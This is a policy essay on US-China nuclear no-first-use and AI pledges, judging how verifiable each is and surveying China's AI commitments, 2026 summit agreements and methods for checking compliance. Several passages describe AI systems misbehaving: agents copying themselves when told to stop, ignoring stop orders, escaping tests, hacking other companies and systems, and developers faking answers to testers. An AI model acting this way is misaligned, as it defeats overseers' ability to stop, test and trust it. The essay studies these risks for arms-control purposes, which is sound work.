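Mount and Zhao both think NFU could be useful even though Washington will not declare it, but they would start in different places.

Mount argues that carrying out a no-first-use (NFU) policy may be easier and more consequential than declaring one. An American president could tell the Pentagon to prepare non-nuclear options for likely wars, so that the choice would never be between a nuclear strike and surrender. The president could also direct that the size and readiness of the American force not depend on striking an enemy's nuclear weapons first. Another possibility is a "nuclear necessity" rule, under which the president would not consider nuclear weapons for any objective that conventional weapons could achieve.

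These steps would lower the risk of American first use, and Mount expects them to avoid a fight with Congress or the allies, partly because they are less visible than a change in declared policy. For the same reason, they would do little to reassure Beijing about American intentions. Chinese analysts cannot read presidential guidance and would have to infer it from budgets, exercises and deployments.

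Zhao wants experts linked to the U.S. and Chinese governments to agree on criteria for judging whether a country's forces, technology, alert practices and doctrine are consistent with NFU. Neither government would have to change its policy first. The criteria would apply to both countries, and Zhao says that because China's arsenal is growing, the United States is no longer the only one that has to show its words match its forces. Mount supports such a discussion and suggests asking China how its pledge applies to conventional strikes on the mainland, on its command systems or on bases that mix nuclear and conventional missiles.

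Zhao proposes a no-first-use agreement between China and the United States that would apply only to a war over Taiwan. In such a war, neither country would use nuclear weapons first in or around the island, or against the other's territory or forces. The agreement would settle whether China's existing no-first-use pledge covers territory it claims. The United States would keep its existing nuclear commitments to Japan and South Korea in other conflicts.

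Mount doubts that either government would value a conditional promise. China presents NFU as a moral principle that applies everywhere, and many American officials now oppose NFU in general rather than for particular wars. He also argues that the United States would have to keep first-use options for other conflicts, so it could not change its forces to make a Taiwan agreement believable. This objection is serious because the same bombers and submarines could serve in Korea or the Taiwan Strait. Zhao's proposal would be more precise than any pledge China has made, but no easier to verify.

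Neither author describes an inspection, but one could be modeled on those under New START. Suppose China declared that 100 missiles in silos had no warheads attached, and let inspectors check 10 chosen at random. If 10 of the 100 secretly had warheads, the inspectors would have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one. If 30 did, the chance would be about 98 percent. China could still attach warheads after the inspectors left, but that would take time, and satellites might detect it.

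China would have strong reasons to refuse. Inspectors would learn which silos contained missiles, and China would have to promise to keep those missiles in a condition that slows its retaliation. It would probably ask the United States, which keeps its land-based missiles armed and ready to launch, to do the same. But a visit to a few silos in publicly known locations would reveal less than a list of mobile launchers.

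### Four tests for a pledge

The earlier promises failed in different ways, and each failure suggests a question to ask of a new one.

A precise pledge names the act it forbids and settles likely disputes in advance. Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge did not define "first", and Warsaw Pact officers could plan to strike as soon as they detected NATO's preparations.

A pledge is checkable only if outsiders can observe a breach. Weinberger could count Soviet SS-20 missiles, but he could not see whether Soviet plans had changed. For a nuclear pledge, outsiders have to detect the breach before the weapon explodes, so they must be able to observe preparations to use it.

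**Would breaking the pledge harm the state that made it?** Sanctions gave China a reason to restrain its hackers in 2015. Few Western officials believed the Soviet Union's pledge, so it had little trust to lose by abandoning it.

**Is it slow to reverse?** When reversing a pledge takes days or months, other countries have time to respond. But crews can retarget a missile in seconds. North Korea said around the time of its first nuclear test in 2006 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and later threatened first strikes.

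| Commitment | Precise? | Breach observable in time? | Costly to break? | Slow to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet NFU, 1982 | No, "first" undefined | No | Hardly | No |
| Non-targeting statements | Yes | No | No | No, seconds |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly, depends on motive | Often | Yes, while sanctions threatened | No |
| China's own NFU pledge | Partly, disputed cases remain | Partly, through posture | In peacetime, much less in a losing war | The words no, the posture somewhat |
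| Treaty proposed in 2024 | Partly, same disputed cases | No provision | Somewhat more than a unilateral pledge | No notice period |
| Warheads off missiles, with inspections | Yes | Usually | Yes, if discovery brings a response | Hours to days |

Some of these tests matter more than others. The non-targeting pledge is precise but nearly worthless, because nobody can observe a breach and either party can reverse it at once. The hacking commitment was vaguer, but victims could detect violations and Washington could punish them. It is the only one of the three earlier promises that coincided with a measured change in behaviour.

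Making a pledge slow to reverse can leave a force more exposed to a first strike, so failing the last test is weak evidence of bad intentions. Failing the first test is harder to excuse, because China could say whether its pledge allows disputed cases, such as launch on warning, without revealing where its launchers are.

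## What China has pledged about AI so far

China has published far more about how people should control AI than about the AI systems its armed forces have. In some texts it promises to do or avoid something itself, and in others it states a principle for all countries. Most of what it announced with the United States in 2026 was an agreement to talk. These differences matter because foreigners can sometimes detect when a government breaks a promise about its own conduct, but nobody can show that it has broken a principle such as "AI for good".

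### Human control over nuclear weapons

China's most specific pledge on AI is about nuclear weapons. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's summary. The Chinese summary included the same point. Both leaders also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

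The United States, Britain and France had already declared that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China did so six months later, when Xi agreed to the Lima statement, but Russia was not a party to it.

This human-control pledge is a shared view that each government recorded in its own summary. Biden and Xi signed nothing, and they did not define "control" or "decision". Suppose an AI program classifies radar signals as incoming missiles and recommends a strike, and a leader approves it two minutes later. This would not clearly break the pledge, because a human made the decision, even if the leader had no time to check the program's assessment. Neither government disclosed in its summary whether it uses AI in early warning or nuclear command.

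China repeats its no-first-use pledge in almost every document on nuclear policy, but it has not done the same with its human-control pledge. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office describes nuclear command as highly centralised and credits strict laws and "reliable technical means" with preventing unauthorised or accidental launches. Neither that passage nor the section on AI mentions the Lima statement, though the AI section calls for humans to control "all relevant weapons systems", which presumably include nuclear ones.

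China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also left AI out of the paragraphs on command and safety in its 2026 NPT report. The NPT conference ended without an agreed document, so it neither strengthened the human-control pledge nor extended it to Russia. The omissions from China's own documents are weak evidence that it has changed its position. China never regularly repeated the human-control pledge, so omitting it means much less than omitting no first use did in 2013.

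### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation announced there that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

The reach of such a ban would depend on its definition. In a working paper for the same meeting, China listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

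- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- It acts without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities beyond what people expected.

The ban would apparently cover only weapons with all five features. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself would not be banned if its operator could call it back. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that might kill their own troops, so China would give up very little by accepting this ban.

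China also proposed banning only the use of these weapons, which would leave it free to develop, test and stockpile them. One practical argument for this limit is that civilian robots need much of the same software, so negotiators would struggle to separate civilian from military development. But neither the proposal nor China's no-first-use pledge reveals anything about what it is building.

In July 2022 China submitted another working paper, which divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones that governments should ban and acceptable ones that they should regulate. The unacceptable weapons were again those with the five characteristics. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as humans kept control and could suspend them at any time. This standard is more useful than the proposed ban because it applies to weapons that armed forces want. But outsiders could hardly check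 compliance with it without examining a weapon's software and communications.

China has been cautious about going further. In December 2023 it abstained when the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution that expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked the secretary-general to report on them.

### A promise not to race

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on regulating military uses of AI to a CCW review conference. In it, China asked all countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, to avoid seeking absolute military advantage, and to keep weapons under human control. These principles are meant for every country, and China did not support them with any information about its own systems.

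The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper repeats much of this in its section on military AI and adds that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law. The section's one plain promise about China's own conduct is that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race with other countries".

The promise is hard to test because the white paper does not define an AI arms race. It does list what guides China's military AI, including national security requirements, the practical needs of defence and "global military revolution trends". If the United States fielded thousands of AI-guided drones, China could cite those trends and build thousands too without admitting to a race. Li made a similar argument about nuclear weapons when he distinguished races for dominance from build-ups driven by insecurity.

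The white paper is also vague about safeguards. China "highlights the necessity" of a quality control system and a mechanism for responding to risks, but the wording leaves it unclear whether China already has either.

China is more forthcoming in other parts of the same document. In space, it registers the objects it launches, gives notice before spacecraft re-enter the atmosphere, and opens some launch sites to the public. It reports arms transfers to a UN register and has sent the UN its military spending figures every year since 2007. The AI section lists no comparable practice and does not use the word "transparency".

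### Three summits on responsible military AI

Outside the UN, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits have produced three texts, none of them legally binding. China endorsed the first, a short call to action, in The Hague in February 2023, along with the United States and dozens of other governments. It attended the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not join the roughly 60 governments that endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but China and the United States declined.

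In the white paper, the State Council Information Office objects to rules written by "certain country blocs" and wants the UN to lead, which may explain China's later refusals. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which hosted the summits, are all American allies. But China endorsed the 2023 text, even though the Netherlands hosted that summit. It may have found a brief call to action easier to accept than a longer list of measures. The United States also refused in 2026, which makes it harder to treat China's refusal as a sign of unusual secrecy or ambition.

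### What Chinese companies have signed

Some Chinese AI companies have promised more disclosure than their government has, though only about their own models. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

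Anyone can check whether a company has kept the first part of this promise, to publish a framework. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and none of the three Chinese companies met it. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check because the company does most of the testing itself.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic set of safety commitments through an industry association. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about them. Neither set of commitments binds the Chinese government or covers its armed forces.

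Chinese companies have revealed more about capability by releasing models than by signing commitments. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine how the model responds, which let anyone with enough computing power run and test it. Foreign engineers could measure R1's abilities, but they could not learn from the weights whether the Chinese military used the model, or for what purpose.

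### The Washington summit of September 2026

Xi raised AI with President Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", probably a reference to US restrictions on advanced chip sales to China. In the ministry's account, his remarks on AI did not mention nuclear weapons or the armed forces, which made them broader and much less precise than the Lima statement.

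Trump's position was less settled. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the talks, in which Trump agreed that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. That week he also told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

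Both governments then announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports both, with the next round of the dialogue in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also lists both, with the next exchange due "by November 2026".

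The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's announcement kept "artificial intelligence". The difference would matter if officials had to decide whether to raise an event through the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise, or what each side would tell the other. An AI program that broke into a bank without instructions might qualify, as might a military drone that fired by mistake. Neither announcement indicates that the channel was already working.

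Trade officials have handled much of this work. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under that arrangement, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Berkowitz reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials before the summit. Trade and finance officials can discuss the safety of commercial models, but they don't command nuclear forces.

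The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes this as a separate agreement and reports that China's one-page statement gave few details. A military accident involving AI could therefore fall under either arrangement, or both.

### What happened in November

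It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. Such an exchange would have disclosed something about how each country tests its models, though not necessarily what the models can do.

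Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and wanted to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or progress on the incident channel. The November exchange in the fact sheet may have been the presidents' conversation, since IANS reported in September that the fact sheet appeared to refer to the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but Xinhua does not say whether it will cover AI.

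Bessent described a more substantial result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He also phrased it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

If China accepted this, it went beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence is weaker, because both governments recorded the Lima statement, while Bessent was one American official speaking on television. Xinhua's English and Chinese accounts don't mention military AI. Bessent may have been describing a private agreement, or he may have read a military meaning into Xi's general remark about human control.

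His two versions also differ in what they would allow. The first would forbid a drone to select and destroy a single truck on its own, because that is a military decision. The second would allow it, because destroying one truck is not a major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

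### What the pledges reveal, and the American record

The table sorts China's undertakings by what they commit someone to do and by what outsiders learn about capability.

| Undertaking | What kind of commitment | Who made it | Capability revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using fully autonomous weapons, 2018 | Proposal for a treaty | China | None |
| Position paper on military AI, 2021 | Principles for all states | China | None |
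| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Principle that both leaders affirmed | China and the United States | None |
| No AI arms race, 2025 | Promise about conduct | China | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreement to talk | China and the United States | None so far, possibly some through use |
| Human role in military AI decisions, 2026 | Unclear, known from Bessent's account | China and the United States, according to Bessent | None |
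| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Promise about conduct, including publication | Three Chinese companies, among others | Some, about commercial models, if companies publish |

None of the Chinese government pledges in the table reveals what AI the armed forces have. Beijing has not defended this by ranking intentions above capabilities, as it does for nuclear weapons. The white paper uses the phrase "transparency in intentions and policies" in its nuclear section but not in its AI section, and Xi did not use it in his reported remarks on AI in Washington or Shenzhen. Calling China's AI pledges "transparency of intentions" is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because these pledges also describe how China intends to behave and not what it has. Chinese officials have not claimed that the pledges are a substitute for disclosure.

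American declarations are more detailed in places. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the analysis a president receives, which the Lima statement does not clearly cover. The present administration may not feel bound by that review, since Colby has praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term. But Congress wrote into the defence law for 2025 a similar principle, that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

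For other weapons, the Pentagon publishes its internal rule, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive thus covers development, which China left out of its proposed ban. But it does not prohibit any type of weapon, and officials can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The word "appropriate" is also no more precise than China's "human control".

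The United States also drafted a political declaration on military AI, which dozens of governments have endorsed but China has not. The first version, in February 2023, included a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. The United States had removed it by November, when other governments began to join, so the American text also became less specific as it gained supporters.

The United States and China differ most clearly in what they disclose about spending. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and divided the sum among aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and software. China reports its military spending to the UN but publishes no such figure for AI. A budget shows the scale of an effort and some of its priorities, but not how well the weapons work. The United States has also disclosed little about AI in nuclear command. General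 Cotton said in 2024, when he headed Strategic Command, that AI could help leaders decide faster but must never make the decision for them. He did not identify the systems that would use it.

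## Which AI pledges could stand in for disclosure

China could keep its AI systems secret and still offer other governments more detailed promises about them. At least five are worth considering:

- People control every step of a nuclear launch.
- No AI-enabled attack on another country's nuclear command systems.
- No first use of autonomous cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure.
- No deployment of AI systems that their developers cannot control.
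- Prompt notice to other governments of serious AI incidents.

Bessent announced the incident notice proposal on 20 September 2026, days before the Washington summit. The wordings below for the other four pledges are hypothetical, although some build on existing government or company promises. To replace disclosure, each pledge would have to do well on the four tests: being precise, observable in time, damaging to whoever breaks it and slow to reverse.

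### Human control at every step of a launch

The Lima statement of 2024 left "control" and "decision" undefined. A fuller version might read: "No automatic system will order or start a nuclear launch, even if the armed forces lose contact with the leadership. Before any launch, an officer will compare an AI program's warning with the sensor data behind it." This would rule out automatic retaliation, and it would bar a leader from approving a launch on a machine's unchecked advice. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear launch, points out that automation could also enter early warning and targeting, so a thorough pledge would cover those stages too.

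China would break a pledge to keep nuclear launches under human control if it installed a program that sent the launch order whenever it detected nuclear explosions and could not reach the Central Military Commission. Satellites would show the same missiles and antennas as before, because the program could run on ordinary computers in a bunker. Foreign governments might learn of the program from a defector or a leaked manual. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system called Perimeter in the 1980s and never announced it.

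Even so, a promise not to automate nuclear launches would be fairly believable, because a faulty program could start a war that destroyed China. The main temptation to break it would be fear that an American strike might kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* also concludes that there are ways to make nuclear threats more credible, even threats that serve aggressive goals. But a government that automated its launches to frighten others would have to tell them, which would reveal that it had broken its promise.

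The most useful part of such a pledge would probably be negotiating its terms. China and the United States could tell each other at which stages they allow AI, without naming any program. That would be a small disclosure of capability that neither government has yet offered. The five recognised nuclear powers missed one chance to discuss the subject in the spring, when the NPT review conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

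### Nuclear command systems as a forbidden target

A second promise might read: "Neither government will use AI to disable or deceive the other's systems for detecting a nuclear attack and commanding its nuclear forces." American and Chinese experts have discussed this kind of restraint for years, usually as a limit on cyberattacks in general.

If a Chinese AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) found a flaw in a ground station for American early-warning satellites, it could plant code to blank the station's screens on command. American defenders might find the code, perhaps only once it runs, but they could rarely prove that an AI had planted it. Limiting the pledge to "AI-enabled" attacks would therefore let any culprit claim that no AI was involved. The same break-in could also be for spying, which the pledge's wording allows.

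A ban on entering these systems at all would be easier to apply. Intelligence agencies on both sides would probably resist it, since they want to know whether the other country is preparing to launch. A country whose warning system was breached might also keep quiet, because a public accusation would reveal that the system was vulnerable.

China has its own reasons to want this promise in peacetime. Its nuclear force is smaller than the American one and depends on commanders who can still send orders after an attack. In a conventional war, however, China would be tempted to break the promise. The satellites that warn the United States of nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones heading for Guam, so blinding those satellites would help Chinese forces attack the island.

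### Autonomous attacks on power, water and hospitals

The closest AI equivalent of China's nuclear no-first-use pledge would be a promise not to be the first to attack another country's civilian infrastructure with software that chooses its own targets. This would add to an existing norm. In 2015, a UN group of government experts, including Chinese and American ones, agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber operations that violate international law.

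A breach might come in the first hours of a war over Taiwan, when Chinese AI agents cut off Guam's electricity. Everyone would notice the blackout, but investigators might need weeks to trace it and might never learn whether a person had picked the targets. China could reply that the grid is not civilian because it also supplies American bases, or that American hackers had attacked first. Three words in the pledge, "first", "civilian" and "autonomous", would thus be in dispute, and outsiders would see the breach only after the damage was done.

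In peacetime, outsiders mostly find preparations, which a no-first-use pledge would permit. In February 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. China denied involvement. Even if the agencies were right, the intrusions would not have broken the pledge, because nobody had switched anything off.

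A promise not to plant disruptive code in civilian networks would be more useful, and it wouldn't need to mention AI. Security firms could find violations one at a time and build up a record, as they did after the 2015 commitment on commercial hacking.

### Systems that their developers cannot control

The next candidate is a pledge that China will not deploy, or let companies deploy, an AI system that its developer cannot reliably stop and correct. The Chinese companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have made a similar promise about intolerable risks. Xi has stated only general principles. According to Xinhua, he called for human control of AI in Shenzhen but did not name anything that China would refuse to deploy.

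A company would break the pledge if it sold an agent for managing computer networks that had copied itself elsewhere when told to stop during tests. Foreign customers could test the product, but they couldn't see the company's own test results or a version it used only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses and fake the product's answers, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the American research organisation RAND.

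A strict reading of a pledge to keep AI under control would forbid some of the openness that has made Chinese AI visible. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Chinese companies would have to stop publishing their most capable models, or the government would have to define "control" more loosely for them. If the companies stopped publishing, a promise about intentions would leave foreigners knowing less about capabilities.

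### Notice of serious incidents

Bessent's proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal when he announced it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November both governments had accepted a channel in principle, but neither had said publicly who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

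A pledge to alert each other to AI incidents would be easier to keep than most because both countries gain from it. If a Chinese agent escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers, a quick call could stop American officials from treating the break-in as an attack. Lim and Kok interviewed Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). He said the two governments only have to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, and don't need to trust each other first. Sun also wants them to name contact points and agree on how to classify incidents.

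If Beijing had pledged to report escaped AI agents but kept silent about an escape it knew of on Monday, American investigators might trace the agent to China on Friday and work out when its developer had noticed. They could then show that Beijing had broken the pledge, and when. An accident contained within a Chinese or American laboratory would be much harder for the other country to detect.

One reported American accident shows how much a threshold matters. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report about an analyst at US special operations command who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were already airborne when a senior analyst caught the mistake and the military called off its plan to board the ship.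 The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, a chatbot nearly caused an armed confrontation, and China could have learned of it only if Washington had disclosed it.

A less dramatic case also shows the need for a notification threshold. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. If governments had to give notice of every such event, officials might soon stop reading the notices. But a very high threshold would let them hide embarrassing accidents. Huxiu says that the unsettled question is who decides what counts as serious, and that China does not want the United States to decide alone.

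The channel also depends on governments answering calls. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, as Lim and Kok recall. The channel includes no private companies, although a company would usually know about an accident first. OpenAI has called for secure channels between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

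The table applies the four tests to each of the promises.

| Pledge | Who proposed it | Precise? | Breach observable in time? | Costly to break? | Slow to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control at every launch step | Hypothetical, extends the Lima statement | Yes, if it lists the stages | Rarely | Yes, it risks accidental war | Software no, training somewhat |
| No AI-enabled attack on nuclear command | Hypothetical | No, AI's role is hard to prove | Sometimes | In peacetime, less in a war | No |
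| No first autonomous attack on civilian infrastructure | Hypothetical, modelled on NFU | No, three disputed words | Only after the damage | In peacetime, less in a war | No |
| No deployment of uncontrollable systems | Hypothetical, extends company promises | Not without agreed tests | Partly, for products on sale | Somewhat, through lost customers | No |
| Notice of serious incidents | The United States, and both governments agreed in principle | Not yet | Often, if the incident harms outsiders | Somewhat, the other side may stop sharing | No, but silences add up |

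All five pledges could be reversed quickly. Incident notice is still the most promising, because governments could use it often enough to learn whether it works. The launch pledge would be harder to check, but it is the one China has the strongest reason of its own to keep.

### Good intentions and competent engineering

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear weapons policy is a satisfactory template for AI arms control. That is mostly right for the launch and command-system pledges, since both concern what a government would deliberately do with its own forces. The template fits much less well when the danger is an accident.

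A no-first-use pledge is about what a leader would choose to do, and a leader can keep it by not giving an order. Sincerity is not enough to keep a promise to deploy only controllable AI, because the developer also has to know how to build and test such a system. In July 2026, according to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have learned very little about that risk from a sincere promise by OpenAI never to attack other companies.

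A developer that sincerely intends to release only controllable systems may still release an unsafe one if its tests miss rare failures. Suppose an agent ignores an order to stop once in every 1,000 tasks, on average, and its developer tests it on 100 tasks. The agent has about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of passing every test, so the developer will probably release it. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will ignore about 1,000 orders a day. With 3,000 tests, the developer would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

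A foreign government would therefore learn more from the number and kind of tests than from the promise, so the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in November could matter more than another statement of principle.

AI systems can also cause harm during development, before a deployment pledge applies. Both the Australian intrusion and the test escape imagined above begin at that stage. A nuclear weapon in storage can have an accident too, but it cannot try to escape, as an AI system might.

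China's no-first-use pledge gets much of its credibility from the country's nuclear posture, especially its practice of storing warheads away from missiles. AI has no good equivalent. A developer can copy a model as quickly as moving a file, or retrain it after an inspector has left, so a test shows only how one version behaved on the day it was tested. Patell and Guest describe another difficulty: AI systems help build their successors. A guarantee about today's model would have to carry over to every model it helps create, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

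Patell and Guest ask how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and their reasoning applies equally to Chinese promises. A country that expected AI to give it overwhelming power could gain so much from breaking its word later that it would accept almost any sacrifice now to appear restrained. Damage to its reputation might not deter it either, because it would depend less on other countries. Patell and Guest suggest that such a country could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, though they call the idea speculative. They also stress that such overwhelming power may never be possible, and that rivals who are unsure about it would need less reassurance.

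Private ownership weakens the analogy as well. Beijing commands its missile force, but companies build most of China's leading models and decide much of what happens in their laboratories. The government can order them to follow a pledge, but that won't ensure they notice every fault. Foreigners may still hold the government responsible for what the companies do. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models' output and said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers similarly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as part of American state power.

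### What China could lose by disclosing more

Secrecy about AI can protect a weaker competitor in some of the same ways that secrecy about missiles protects a small force. American officials could use a list of Chinese data centres, with the number and type of chips in each, to judge how well their export controls were working and to decide which suppliers to restrict next. In a war, they could also use it to choose targets. Washington kept the export controls out of the September talks, as Stanciuc notes, so China had little prospect of getting them relaxed in return for such a list.

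Disclosure could also speed up a race. If China revealed a strong unreleased model, American companies would have another reason to hurry. American AI executives already cite Chinese competition as a key reason for their urgency, according to ABC News. Evidence of weakness might encourage the United States to press its advantage. But ignorance can also speed up a race, as the imaginary missile gap of the late 1950s did. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

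China's best argument is that capability figures reveal even less about purpose in AI than they do for nuclear weapons. A stockpile of 600 warheads at least limits how many targets a country could destroy. The same ten thousand AI chips could design medicines one month and search for flaws in foreign power grids the next. Beijing could fairly say that others would learn more from a rule about how it uses the chips than from the number it has.

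That argument supports rules if someone can check whether they are followed, but it doesn't support vague principles or justify secrecy about models that are already public. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a public ranking, which means the American model would win only about 55 percent of direct comparisons. China's secrecy still protects its unreleased models, its total computing power and whatever its armed forces use.

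American developers also have secrets to protect, including model weights and training methods. If the United States asked China to open its laboratories, China could ask for the same in return, and American companies would be among the first to object.

### Checking a rule without seeing the model

Researchers have proposed ways for a country to prove it follows a rule while keeping its models secret. Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Their methods cover projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months.

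Take a rule that no company may widely deploy such a large model until it has passed agreed tests of whether it obeys orders to stop. The company would first declare which model it had trained, on what data and with what code. Inspectors would then need to establish four things:

- The model they are testing is the one the company trained.
- It passes the tests.
- The company's known data centres did not do other large jobs that it left out of its declaration.
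- The country has no large hidden data centres.

Inspectors could check the training by rerunning randomly chosen parts of it and comparing the results. They could do this on a small set of computers that both governments had examined and jointly guarded. The model would stay on those computers, and only the test results would leave. The inspecting country would learn that the model stopped when instructed to during the tests, but not how to build one like it.

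Inspectors could learn what the data centres had been doing from security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things like electricity use. Baker and colleagues add three human sources: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They treat all six as largely independent layers, so a cheat who fooled one might still be caught by another.

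The features inside chips raise a problem of trust. American companies design many of the best AI chips, and Chinese officials might suspect that these contain hidden back doors, just as American officials might suspect Huawei's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world. The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence of how a company had used its computers, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that use was allowed. The method also would not help them find undeclared data centres.

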